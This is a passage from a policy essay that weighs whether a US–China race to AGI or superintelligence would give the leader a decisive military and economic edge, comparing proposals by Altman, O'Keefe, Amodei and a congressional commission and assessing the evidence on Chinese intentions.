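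Amodei's final bargain resembles Aschenbrenner's, but without the promise of noninterference. He hoped that democracies could offer people in authoritarian countries information and AI services that their governments could not block or monitor. He imagined everyone carrying an AI with the skills of Srđa Popović, an activist who helped bring down the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević. This would offer people in China something, but it would also give their government a strong reason to refuse the bargain, because accepting it could help citizens overthrow the government.

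Amodei also held a more cautious view of how fast AI would change the world, which makes it less clear where military superiority would come from. He rejected the idea that AI would transform everything within days, because experiments take time and data and human institutions impose limits. In a footnote he wrote that AI would probably help to build better AI, but with a smaller effect than readers might imagine. His view doesn't rule out a decisive lead, since he still expected enormous progress over five to ten years. But he did not explain how large a lead the coalition would need against a nuclear-armed state or how it would stay ahead.

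The entente passage does not consider safety. Amodei set out to describe a world in which everything goes right with AI, and he explained that he and Anthropic normally spent much more time talking about the risks, so the essay does not show that he thought the risks were small. But he did recommend scaling up quickly without weighing the danger that haste might add. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark called the whole strategy fundamentally flawed. The magazine Current Affairs later criticised Amodei's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies as "shockingly simplistic", and pointed out that he was helping to supply AI to the American military.

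### The commission's race to AGI

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to report on what trade and economic ties with China mean for national security. All 12 commissioners approved its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which contained 32 recommendations. They listed the ten they considered most important, starting with a request that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

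They recommended that Congress authorise and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also recommended that Congress direct the Secretary of Defense to give items in the "artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the highest priority for government orders under a system for supplying defence programmes. Suppliers would have to fill those orders before others.

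The commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", and added that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system could meet the first description without meeting the second, which is closer to superintelligence, so Congress could not tell whether the programme's goal was to match people or go far beyond them, or when it would have succeeded.

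The commission set out its evidence in the chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). The commissioners reasoned that a country that led in key technologies, especially ones that reward whoever gets there first, would tip the balance of power in its favour. They reported that Chinese commentators called it a "Sputnik moment" when Google's AlphaGo program beat China's top player of the board game Go in May 2017. Two months later, the Chinese government published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The commissioners also cited an estimate that state-led investment in China's chip industry had exceeded $150 billion since 2014.

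But they also found that the United States was ahead in AI models, total computing power and advanced chips. They cited an August 2024 estimate that Chinese companies were around five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. Huawei claimed that its best available AI chip achieved up to 80% of the performance of Nvidia's A100 when training language models, but independent analysts found that it improved on earlier Huawei chips by less than advertised.

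This is reasonable evidence that China wanted to lead in AI and was spending heavily to do so. It does not show that China was trying to build AGI, or that AGI would bring the kind of first-mover advantage the commissioners had in mind. Critics complained about this as soon as the report came out. They pointed out that in almost 800 pages the commission had mentioned AGI only where it recommended building it, although one commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. They also noticed a reference to "ChatGPT-3", a model that never existed. That mistake doesn't affect whether the recommendation was right, but it suggests that the commission had not consulted AI specialists closely on the text.

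The commission may have had evidence that the public could not see, since it received classified briefings and could put what it learned into a classified annex. But Michael Kuiken, who had proposed the idea to his fellow commissioners, gave Axios (2025) a different justification in February 2025. He said the United States should assume that China could surprise it at any time, and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was further ahead than expected. This is a reason to prepare for bad news, but no evidence of Chinese restraint could outweigh it.

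Axios also asked the commissioners about the risk of losing control of AGI. Kuiken replied that he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese government, and that the United States would have to confront the risks along the way. His answer makes clear which government he would trust with an AGI it could control, but not what to do about one that nobody could control. The commission's vice chair, Randall Schriver, was not troubled by the Trump administration's reluctance to regulate AI. He said he would worry more if the United States were complacent while China surged ahead.

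The recommendation contains no safety conditions and no offer to China. The commissioners had little faith in negotiation. In late 2023 the two governments had agreed to limited cooperation on several subjects, including AI, but the commission thought China had since kept opposing American policies without changing its own behaviour. The commission also accused China of using the promise of talks on narrow subjects to distract the United States from competing.

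### Where the proposals conflict

| | Altman | O'Keefe | Amodei | U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage sought | Continued leadership in AI | Control of chips and leading models, used to set rules | A clear lead in powerful AI, including military superiority | To acquire AGI first |
| Over whom | Authoritarian governments, including Russia and China | Countries that stay outside the agreement | Authoritarian states | China |
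| Means | Security, infrastructure, export rules and a coalition | Regulation, shared benefits and export controls | Rapid scaling, secure supply chains and chip controls | Federal contracts and top priority for supplies |
| Offer to China or others | Wide access to AI's benefits and global norms | Membership for most countries that follow the rules, with China's place left open | A share of the benefits for those who stop competing | None |
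| Role of safety | Global norms, perhaps with an international agency | The main purpose | Left aside in the entente passage | None in the recommendation |

The commission's programme was less like the Manhattan Project than its name suggests. Kuiken told Axios that the government would work through contracts with AI companies, as he said it had done to build the atomic bomb and put a man on the moon. The commission did not propose Aschenbrenner's secure site or his merger of the leading companies. Its programme was closer to what Altman wanted, which was for private companies to build AI and for the government to help them do it faster. Amodei also called for close cooperation between companies and democratic governments, but did not say which should be in charge.

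O'Keefe had already explained why such an arrangement might undermine safety rules. He thought his scheme would work best if private companies did most of the development and governments regulated them in good faith. He warned that security fears might draw states into building AI themselves, including through government contracts, and that governments might find it harder to regulate their own projects than private ones. Even without a project of their own, they might go easy on a company they saw as a national champion. By November the commission was asking Congress for the kind of contracts he had warned about.

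The proposals also need different kinds of lead over China. Altman and O'Keefe could point to one that already existed in 2024, in American companies and in the allies' control of chip production. This lead gave the allies bargaining power whether or not anyone was about to build superintelligence. But it would shrink as China learned to make its own chips, and the commission found that export controls had helped push Chinese chipmakers to develop faster. Amodei needed a greater lead because his plan relied on the threat of military superiority. The commission wanted to reach AGI before China but did not explain what the United States would do with it.

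Whether the lead should be permanent matters most to the countries that would be behind. O'Keefe wanted to use the lead to create rules that might outlast it, and raised the possibility of agreements with China like those between ideological rivals during the Cold War. Amodei hoped that a temporary lead would become a lasting one. A Chinese leader who believed the United States would follow O'Keefe's plan might decide to join and help write the rules. One who expected the lead to be permanent would have much more reason to spend whatever it took to avoid falling behind.

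Altman and Amodei ran companies that stood to gain from what they recommended. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* noted an undertone in Altman's article that Washington should trust the AI industry to regulate itself. Ma recalled the complaint by Elon Musk and others that OpenAI had abandoned its founding purpose of benefiting all of humanity in pursuit of commercial success. Altman told Axios that AI was much more an issue for the United States than for either political party, which addresses concerns about partisanship but not about self-interest.

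Amodei wrote that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they praise AI's benefits, and that it was bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", or promoting things in which one has a stake. He gave this as a reason for usually talking about risks instead. He did not apply it to the entente, although a policy of scaling up quickly and denying chips to Chinese rivals would suit an American AI company.

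Their interests don't make their arguments wrong, but OpenAI would have wanted more data centres and power plants even if it had no Chinese competitors. O'Keefe's proposal would have been less welcome to his former employer because it would have required companies to meet binding safety standards for their most advanced models. The commission also had a potential conflict of interest, since it recommended contracts that would have gone to leading technology companies while Helberg was a senior adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir.

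## Would the first country to build superintelligence gain a decisive military and economic lead?

Aschenbrenner's main evidence that a technological lead can decide a war is the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. In Situational Awareness he noted that Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to prepare its defences. By his account the coalition barely matched Iraq in troops, tanks and artillery, although attackers normally want three to five times as many soldiers as a dug-in defender. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

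He attributed this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, including guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked better at night and in dust storms. He argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could matter as much, because billions of automated scientists and engineers might fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compared this to armies going from horses and rifles to tanks in a couple of years, then to supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years later.

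He expected a similar change in the economy. Once robots could do physical work, output might grow by tens of percent a year. Within a decade at most, the leading country's economy would be far larger than its rivals', and its factories could produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. He admitted that nobody knows the limits of science or how much practical obstacles would slow progress, but he thought a decisive advantage would not require "godlike" advances.

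### How much a lead would be worth

Aschenbrenner did not calculate how much technology a lead of a given length would bring, but his figures allow a rough estimate. A century of progress in ten years is ten times the normal speed.

| Lead | Speed of military research | Progress made during the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 10 times normal | 20 years |
| 2 months | 10 times normal | 20 months |
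| 2 months | 120 times normal | 20 years |

The table slightly overstates the gap, because a rival working at normal speed would also make two years' progress in two years and end up 18 years behind. A two-year lead still comes close to the bottom of Aschenbrenner's range for the Gulf War, but a two-month lead falls far short. Two months would equal 20 years of progress only if researchers made a century of progress in ten months. The 2026 scorecard reported that the best open Chinese models were three to six months behind the leading closed ones. At ten times normal speed, that gap would equal two and a half to five years of military technology.

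Aschenbrenner had a sudden jump in mind, like the one in Bostrom's example, when he claimed that a lead of months could be decisive. The first superintelligent systems might then be enough to secure that advantage before they were widely used. He suggested that they could shut down a rival's armed forces by hacking, guide small swarms of drones that threatened its leaders, or design biological weapons for which only one side had a cure.

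Such attacks would need few factories, so they would avoid the delay that makes a short lead worth little. But nobody can say in advance how vulnerable a rival's systems would be, and a country with nuclear weapons might retaliate for any of these attacks.

It is also unclear that military research would speed up even tenfold. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper by OpenAI staff, describes a hypothetical scenario in which AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. The US Navy plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines, which will carry nuclear missiles. In the scenario, before the last of them first deployed, the science of finding submarines would be fifty years ahead of where planners had expected it to be at the end of that submarine's life. But this was an illustration, and the paper listed when and how AI would speed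 up militarily useful science among its open questions.

The same paper gives a reason to doubt that more machine thinking automatically means more power. Pruet and colleagues estimated that the United States already had more than five million chips devoted to AI. Running the best reasoning models, those chips could produce several times as much text in a day as all the books ever written. This had not changed the foundations of national power. They suggested that either the models were not yet capable enough or nobody had found the right way to use so much output. Superintelligence would solve the first problem, but if the second is the obstacle, even a huge number of automated scientists might make less difference than Aschenbrenner expected.

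The economic lead also depends on how long a rival stays behind. Suppose the leader's economy grows by 30% a year, which is within Aschenbrenner's range, while its rival's grows by 3%. After ten years, the ratio of the leader's economy to its rival's would have increased about tenfold. If the rival began growing at 30% two years after the leader, the ratio would increase by a factor of only about 1.6, and with a two-month delay it would increase by about 4%. The leader would gain a very large economic lead only if its rival had no comparable AI for most of the decade.

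### Did technology win the Gulf War?

A two-year lead might therefore recreate the technological gap of 1991. Whether it would lead to the same result depends on why the coalition won so easily. In *Victory Misunderstood*, the defence analyst Stephen Biddle (1996) argued that new weapons let the coalition punish Iraqi mistakes far more severely than any earlier army could have. He rejected the usual explanations, which credited either the coalition's technology or the weakness of Iraq's army.

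Biddle's account of the numbers also differs from Aschenbrenner's later one. He found that the coalition clearly outnumbered the Iraqis in the theatre as a whole. But in several important battles the attackers had no such advantage and still won with very few losses, so numbers alone could not explain the result.

His best evidence came from the Battle of 73 Easting, where an American cavalry regiment attacked a brigade of Iraq's elite Republican Guard during a sandstorm. One troop of nine tanks and twelve lighter armoured vehicles hit 37 Iraqi tanks and 32 other vehicles in about 40 minutes. The Iraqis had piled loose sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The mounds did not stop American shells, and as the only landmarks on a flat desert, they showed the Americans where to shoot. Iraqi lookouts also failed to warn the main force. After weeks of bombing, many crews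 probably mistook the opening shots for another air raid and left their tanks for shelters.

The US Army and its research partners had built a detailed computer simulation of the battle, so Biddle could see what changed when the Iraqis made fewer mistakes:

| Scenario | US vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| The battle as the two sides fought it | 2 |
| Iraqis dig in properly, but get no warning | 5 |
| Iraqis get a warning, but do not dig in properly | About 2 |
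| Iraqis dig in properly and get a warning | Almost 50, more than 70% of the force |
| Iraqis make both mistakes, but the US has no thermal sights or control of the air | 40 |

Technology still mattered in the simulation. Without their best equipment, the Americans would have lost 40 vehicles even against an army that made both mistakes. But that equipment helped much less against a competent defence. Digging in and posting reliable lookouts are also cheap, and a country facing a more advanced enemy would have strong reason to do both.

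These were simulations of one battle, and other analysts disputed Biddle's account. One of them thought that either the coalition's technology or its skill would have been enough to win. Biddle also found that the more advanced the attacker's weapons were, the fewer mistakes the defender could get away with. A gap much wider than the one in 1991 might therefore make a successful defence impossible, and superintelligence might make an attacker more skilful as well as better armed. Still, the Gulf War is weak evidence that a 20-year lead would be enough to defeat China, because Iraq's army fought badly.

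### Could the leader disarm a nuclear power?

A country has a second-strike capability if it can answer a nuclear attack with a devastating strike of its own. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who write about technology and national security, discussed whether AI could remove this capability in an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast. Lalwani said a first strike would be suicidal as long as both sides could hit back hard enough.

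Wealth alone does not overcome nuclear deterrence. The United States is about 15 times as wealthy as Russia, according to a summary of the interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, yet Russia's nuclear weapons still limit how far Washington can push it. That gap is larger than the one that would open between two economies of equal size if one grew 30% a year and the other 3% for a decade. Commentary from LawAI, a research institute for law and AI, argues that nuclear deterrence, not AGI itself, remains the most important element of the AGI race.

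Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence. He expected better sensors to find even the quietest submarines, and imagined millions or billions of mouse-sized drones slipping across borders to sabotage nuclear forces. He also thought robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. As an early sign of what missile defence could do, he cited an Iranian attack on Israel in which, he wrote, the defenders intercepted 99% of 300 missiles. But at that rate three missiles would still get through, and if they carried nuclear warheads, they could destroy three cities.

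The most detailed recent case on his side is *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale 2026). Govind Pimpale, who works on AI policy rather than nuclear strategy, thought AI could make it possible to disarm a nuclear power by the mid-2030s. His argument is mostly about cost. An attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and missile silos almost simultaneously, stop the enemy from launching when it detected the attack, and shoot down whatever survived. Pimpale thought all of this was physically possible but had been too expensive.

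**Submarines.** A moving submarine sometimes leaves a wake on the surface that radar satellites can detect. Pimpale proposed watching the oceans with a large constellation of these satellites, along with others that send out pulses of light. The pulses could reveal even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface, but only in clear weather. Underwater drones would then have to follow each submarine, because the satellites could see it only occasionally.

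Winter-Levy and Lalwani agreed that AI could help combine data from many sensors. But the ocean is vast and noisy, and the attacker would have to find every submarine at once. If an enemy had ten submarines at sea and the attacker had an independent 95% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all would be only about 60%. Even at 99% for each submarine, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one survived, and according to Pimpale a single submarine can carry hundreds of warheads. In practice the chances would not be independent, because a method that worked very well might find all the submarines, while an unexpected flaw might hide several.

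**Mobile launchers.** China and Russia can move some of their missiles by road. Pimpale expected the same radar satellites to find them, and the launchers are easy to destroy once found. But the defender has more ways to respond on land. Winter-Levy and Lalwani mentioned decoys, camouflage, tunnels, moving at night and attacks on the satellites.

An attacker might try to stop the order to retaliate from getting through. Pimpale considered it unlikely that AI could hack early-warning systems outright, but thought it might confuse or delay them. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Jim Mitre drew on his work at RAND to tell a Senate subcommittee that AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack so effective that the victim could not launch a cyberattack in return. That would be a serious advantage, but in his example the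 victim would still have its nuclear missiles.

A government that feared losing contact with its forces could also tell them in advance what to do if they heard nothing. Biddle described a simple version in ordinary warfare, where commanders can agree to treat a lookout's silence as a warning. Such orders would be much more dangerous with nuclear weapons, because a broken radio could start a war, but they would make disabling the command system a less reliable way to prevent retaliation.

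Pimpale uses missile defence as an example of how AI could change the balance. If an interceptor costs $10 million and a missile costs $1 million, the defender loses by trying to match each new missile. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, building interceptors would become cheaper than building missiles. He envisaged tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, an idea that the United States considered in the 1980s and abandoned because of its cost.

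But Pimpale forecast that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper, and his example requires interceptors to become a hundred times cheaper. A tenfold fall would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. That might still be enough for an attacker that had already destroyed most of its enemy's missiles on the ground and had to stop only the rest.

Even a tenfold fall in costs would be hard to achieve by automating office work alone. Pimpale looked at the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development took up 28% to 48% of their spending, and sales and administration another 21% or 22%. If AI made all of that free, producing and launching the rockets would still cost 31% to 51% of the original total, so overall costs would fall by a factor of two or three. Pimpale did expect AI to reduce production costs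 too, since they include engineers' salaries and expensive components, and he thought military projects had more waste to cut than commercial ones. He said his forecast didn't depend on robots, but a tenfold fall seems much more plausible with them.

Pimpale also considered the moral reluctance to use nuclear weapons. During the Cold War, fallout from a successful first strike would probably have killed tens of millions of people. Citing 2017 research showing that modern missiles are accurate enough to use much smaller warheads, he estimated that a disarming strike might kill tens of thousands. Leaders might find such an attack easier to contemplate, but they would still have to believe it would work the first time against a prepared enemy.

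Time may be a bigger obstacle than any single technology. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of its radar constellation in 2028. A country with a two-year lead would have to design, build and launch the satellites, drones and interceptors before its rival also had superintelligence. If it took longer, the rival could use its own superintelligence to design better decoys and quieter submarines, or to attack the satellites.

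On the other hand, a rival might never catch up. The forum post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons probably only give a country time to make its deterrent harder to destroy, and that a country without comparable AI could not do this quickly enough and would eventually lose its power. Pimpale agreed that a country could respond by building more missiles, but thought the leader might be able to counter each new one for less than it cost. This is a good argument that a permanent lead would be dangerous even for a rival with nuclear weapons, but it is much weaker for a lead of a few months or years.

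Some defence writers accept the stronger claim without this kind of analysis. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by Marine Corps University Press, Zweibelson (2026) called AGI the ultimate asymmetric weapon, exceeding even nuclear precedents. He described his discussion as theoretical. It begins with a fictional history in which American AGI makes incoming missiles useless by 2030, and it borrows Aschenbrenner's comparison between AGI and the move from atomic to hydrogen bombs. The idea had reached military writers by 2026, but Zweibelson adds no independent evidence that such a missile defence is possible.

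### How a new technology reaches an army

New weapons matter only once armed forces have them and know how to use them. In *Engines of power* (2023), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, and Allan Dafoe, a researcher at DeepMind, studied how long this takes for general-purpose technologies such as steam power, electricity and computers. These technologies keep improving, have uses in many parts of the economy, and deliver their full benefits only when people change other machines and habits to fit. Factories, for example, got the most out of electricity after they had new machine tools with their own motors.

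Ding and Dafoe argued that technologies such as electricity and AI strengthen armies slowly and in many small ways. Electricity improved communications, fortifications, transport and the aiming of guns, and made the industries that supplied the army more productive. The dynamo dates from 1866, but armies did not use electricity widely until about the Second World War. A similar delay after the AI breakthroughs of the early 2010s would put the full military effects of AI at around the 2050s.

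Russia's experience shows why inventing or buying the technology may not be enough. Before the First World War the Russian military paid for electrical research, trained scientists and subsidised domestic companies. It built good electric mines, and in 1904 it was the first to use electronic countermeasures in combat. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and imported essential parts, which it could no longer get once the war began. At the Battle of Tannenberg its army had so few means of communication and so little ability to encrypt messages that the Germans knew its marching orders. Russia lost the battle, and the Germans captured 100,000 men.

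To check whether Russia was simply backward, Ding and Dafoe also looked at its submarines, which required a narrower set of skills. Russia came much closer to Britain in submarines. It launched the world's first minelaying submarine in 1912, and its best submarines were as good as foreign ones. A country with weak industry could keep up in one specialised weapon, but not in a technology that depended on engineers and suppliers throughout the economy.

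Aschenbrenner's government project would make sense if superintelligence were more like a submarine or an atomic bomb, which a determined government can develop in a few places. But if it is more like electricity, the country that spreads it through its factories and armed forces could end up stronger than the one that built it first.

Ding later applied the argument to whole economies in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. Wellisz (2024) summarised its claim in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review for the International Monetary Fund: broad adoption matters more for long-run growth than dominance in a few leading industries. RAND's Mitre told the Senate he thought the ability to adopt a technology had usually mattered more for armed forces than being first to a breakthrough. Pruet and colleagues heard the same point from people who had run armed forces. Richard Danzig, a former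 US Secretary of the Navy, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut.

Under this argument, rivals could still end up unequal. Other scholars had suggested that AI might narrow the gap between armed forces because commercial technology spreads easily. Ding and Dafoe replied that the strongest militaries could increase their advantage if they had better links to industry and more ordinary AI engineers. Adoption can differ widely even between rich countries. They calculated that the United States had almost twice as many computers per person as Japan between 2000 and 2005, decades after the first personal computers.

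They also warned against treating electricity as an exact guide to AI, because some AI systems can act on their own. Superintelligence might therefore do much of the adapting that took people decades, such as redesigning factories, training workers and writing the army's new manuals. The estimate of the 2050s assumes that people do this work at roughly the speed they did in the past, so it does not establish how quickly superintelligence would spread.

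### When the first country could still pull away

The first country to build superintelligence would have its best chance of a lasting lead if the AI could also solve the problems of adoption. The AI would have to design weapons that existing factories could make, or design new factories and the robots to build them. Generals and officials would have to trust its advice quickly. Fear of an enemy might make adoption faster than it was with electricity, but the country would still need enough steel and electric power.

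The American case for racing is weaker if a country needs factories and power stations to make use of a lead in superintelligence. Aschenbrenner thought that if China could do one thing better than the United States, it was building things. China might then gain more military power than the United States, even with slightly worse AI. An American lead would be most valuable in the applications that need the least construction, such as hacking and planning.

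The leader would also have to stop others from copying its systems. If China stole an automated researcher, as Aschenbrenner feared, a two-year lead would shrink to however long the theft took. The leader might prevent this with better security than the companies had in 2024, or by improving its AI so fast that a stolen copy was soon out of date. The second would again require progress far faster than ten times the normal speed.

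The lead would then have to last until the new weapons were ready. A cyberattack might take days, but replacing an army's equipment would probably take years, even with robot factories. Developing the ability to track every submarine at sea would probably take years too. A rival could watch most of that construction from space and would have time to add missiles, hide them better, or attack the project before it was finished.

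## Was there a race with China, or did the argument help to create one?

In 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted that China would try to build superintelligence, while the commissioner Jacob Helberg said it was already racing towards AGI. Critics doubted that China was racing, and some warned that Americans who kept saying so could push it into a race it had not joined.

People on both sides of the debate use the word "race" loosely. China openly competes with the United States over AI products, chips and influence abroad. The dispute is about whether its government is trying to reach AGI or superintelligence first and so gain a lasting advantage over everyone else.

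### What the Chinese government wants

The Chinese government's main AI policy, "AI Plus", aims to spread the technology across the economy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the policy makes no reference to AGI or superintelligence. The policy resembles Internet Plus, a 2015 policy for bringing the internet into different industries, and its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and cope with demographic change. According to ITnews' *Китай робить штучний інтелект абсолютним стратегічним пріоритетом*, a Ukrainian report, officials want AI to reach 70% of the economy by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

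By December 2026 officials were already claiming success. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported in *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) that the "overall penetration rate" of AI in key industries had passed 80%. In the same week the industry ministry said that over 30% of large industrial companies used AI, according to 24 Chasa's Bulgarian report *Основният сектор на индустрията за изкуствен интелект в Китай надхвърли 1,2 трилиона*. The two figures must measure different things, so they are poor evidence of how far AI has spread, but they show that officials want to be judged on how widely it is used. Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency, told reporters that the next priorities included mining, work at height and disaster response.

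The Chinese government does mention AGI in its five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, released in March 2026, where it said China would "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The Transformer journalist took this cautious wording to mean that the government had not committed to any particular approach. The Chinese term is also less dramatic than the English one, because it translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a tool with many uses.

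Officials at China's planning agency have compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Ding and Dafoe defended a similar view. If Chinese leaders see AI this way, they have reason to care more about how widely their companies use it than about which country first builds the most capable system.

They are much more emphatic about not depending on foreign suppliers. According to ECNS's *AI push moves innovation into everyday life* (2026), the party's proposals for the five-year plan called for self-reliance in chips, algorithms and data. TechRadar's *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity* reports that Xi, at his first formal meeting with ministers in 2026, called AI an "epoch-making technological transformation" and likened it to the industrial revolution. He wanted a "whole-of-nation" effort to build up domestic technology.

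At the same meeting Xi warned provincial governments against reckless spending. Earlier spending had left national data centres with unused computing power, which the authorities had begun to sell. A government in an all-out race for AGI would probably gather its best chips for a few enormous training runs. The Transformer journalist found no concerted move to do this.

Some evidence suggests that Chinese leaders take the prospect of very powerful AI more seriously. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Bank of China announcement of 1 trillion yuan (about $145 billion) in investment, and a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. Rendall and colleagues cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. They still concluded a year later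 that China was not obviously trying to reach superintelligence before the United States, "at any rate in public".

China also has an institute devoted to the subject. Its director, Zhu Songchun, sits on a national political advisory body, and in October 2026 he hosted an episode of a People's Daily programme about AI Plus. He called AI a strategic technology leading a new industrial transformation, according to People's Daily Online's *'AI Plus' shapes a new form of intelligent economy* (2026). But Zhu doubts that companies can reach AGI by making language models larger. He thinks AGI needs a body, so that it can act in the physical world. Someone in China could therefore pursue AGI for years without building the giant computing clusters that American observers watch for.

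Public documents are better evidence of what a government wants than of what it doesn't want. Chinese leaders use their plans to tell ministries, provinces and state companies what to do, so false priorities would misdirect them. Wide application of AI is therefore almost certainly a real aim, but a secret AGI project would not appear in a five-year plan.

### What Chinese companies want

Several Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. The chief executives of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, but their companies have had much less money than their American competitors. By the Transformer journalist's count, Zhipu raised around $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, since Alibaba can pay for AI research out of its other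 businesses.

Kyle Chan, who studies China at the Brookings Institution, thinks the companies are competing in other ways, such as making models cheaper to run, getting more people to use them and putting AI into machines. Huang Xiaozhen, who runs sales to businesses at the Chinese company MiniMax, told ECNS that AI would become like "water, electricity or coal". Huang has a commercial reason to describe AI as a utility, but officials describe it that way too.

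Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, explained why this approach suits China. The country has strong manufacturers, plenty of industry-specific data and many mid-level engineers. It has fewer advanced chips and less capital, so Chinese companies would be unwise to rely entirely on scale. If that is why they have held back, their restraint might not last, because companies that already want AGI would have more reason to build larger models if they could get better chips.

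The aims of Chinese AI companies could also change the government's. In the United States, OpenAI had been pursuing AGI for years before a congressional commission called for a national programme, and its executives helped to persuade officials that AGI was possible. DeepSeek or Alibaba might persuade officials in China. Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace who follows Chinese AI policy, thinks the party has long asked what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years. A company that claimed to be five years from AGI could tell officials that AGI would serve those goals within that time.

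### How far behind China is

By the scorecard's estimate, the best open Chinese models were three to six months behind. A writer on Chinese technology for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, also thought China was behind the United States, but not by years. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) says that Western observers had overestimated Chinese progress in the past.

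An estimate like this compares only models that people outside the companies can use and test, and either side may have better ones it has not released. It also depends on the tests, since a model can match another on standard questions and still do worse on long tasks.

The third limit is that catching up may be easier than leading. *Against racing to AGI* cites an argument by Brundage and Werner that each improvement at the frontier costs more than the last, while a company that follows can learn from its competitors' models. One way is distillation, in which a company trains a model on a better model's answers. American companies have accused competitors of doing this through ordinary paid access. A company that relied on distillation could stay a few months behind for years without being able to take the lead.

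The gap in months also leaves out computing power, which limits how many automated researchers a company can run. If an American and a Chinese company had equally good models but the American company had ten times as many chips, it could run ten times as many of these researchers. China might therefore be close behind in model quality but far behind in its ability to start an intelligence explosion.

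Chinese companies have found ways to use fewer chips. TechRadar reported that DeepSeek's model needed roughly one-eleventh of the computing power of comparable models from OpenAI and Meta. Efficiency helps a company match an existing model on a small budget, but American companies can copy published methods and apply them to far more chips. DeepSeek's success was still a reason to doubt that the United States could keep a long lead through chip controls alone.

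None of these measurements can show what China is trying to do. A country might be six months behind because it is racing and losing, or because it is content to follow cheaply and focus on using what others invent.

### The charge that the argument creates the race

In July 2024, a month after "Situational Awareness" appeared, Gideon Futerman, who later wrote *The Manhattan Trap* with Corin Katzke, published a long attack on it. He argued that Aschenbrenner was helping to bring about the dangerous world he claimed to be describing. Futerman based this argument on securitisation theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in a 1998 book.

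Securitisation theory describes how an issue comes to count as a matter of security. Someone with enough authority declares that a threat endangers the survival of something people value, and proposes extraordinary measures. Theorists call the thing under threat the referent object. It is often a state, but can be a religion, a civilisation or humanity. If the audience accepts the claim, governments can do things that ordinary politics would not allow, such as confining people to their homes during a pandemic.

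Futerman illustrated the theory with two countries. Suppose one builds a coal power station near the border, and its pollution kills ten people a year in the other. Nobody would expect the second country to bomb the power station. If the first country instead fired a missile that killed five people, an attack on the launch site would seem quite possible. The number of deaths can't explain the difference, but people treat missiles as a security threat and pollution as a matter for courts and regulators.

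The theory accepts that threats can be real, but it says that a threat's size alone does not determine how governments respond, so it matters how people describe it. Scholars disagree about how much influence these descriptions have. According to E-IR, a website on international relations, the theory's founders thought that only people with political or institutional power could turn an issue into a security issue. Aschenbrenner had no such power in 2024. Futerman replied that groups of experts had influenced governments before, for example on the hole in the ozone layer, and that people with ties to AI safety already held posts in government and at RAND.

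Futerman argued that Aschenbrenner had chosen to protect the United States rather than humanity. He counted 31 uses of "national security" in the essays and six of "humanity". Of seven uses of "existential", he found only one that clearly referred to the danger AI itself posed to humanity, while three described an "existential race" with China. He thought Aschenbrenner came closest to defending everyone in writing of a duty to the free world and all of humanity, though even there he put the free world first.

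Word counts are weak evidence, since a writer can discuss a danger without using a particular word. Aschenbrenner devoted an essay to the danger of losing control of AI. But his argument puts an American victory before safety and a settlement, which supports Futerman's reading. Futerman doubted that a government that had come to see AI as a matter of national survival would use its lead to pursue either.

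Futerman also thought the argument could bring AGI sooner. If AGI was as expensive as Aschenbrenner predicted, perhaps only a government could afford it, and a government would pay only if it believed the nation's survival was at stake. Without that belief, AGI might take much longer to arrive and would be easier to postpone. Events have not supported this part of his case so far, since private companies have made most of the investment in AI in the hope of profit.

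### What Sears's cases show

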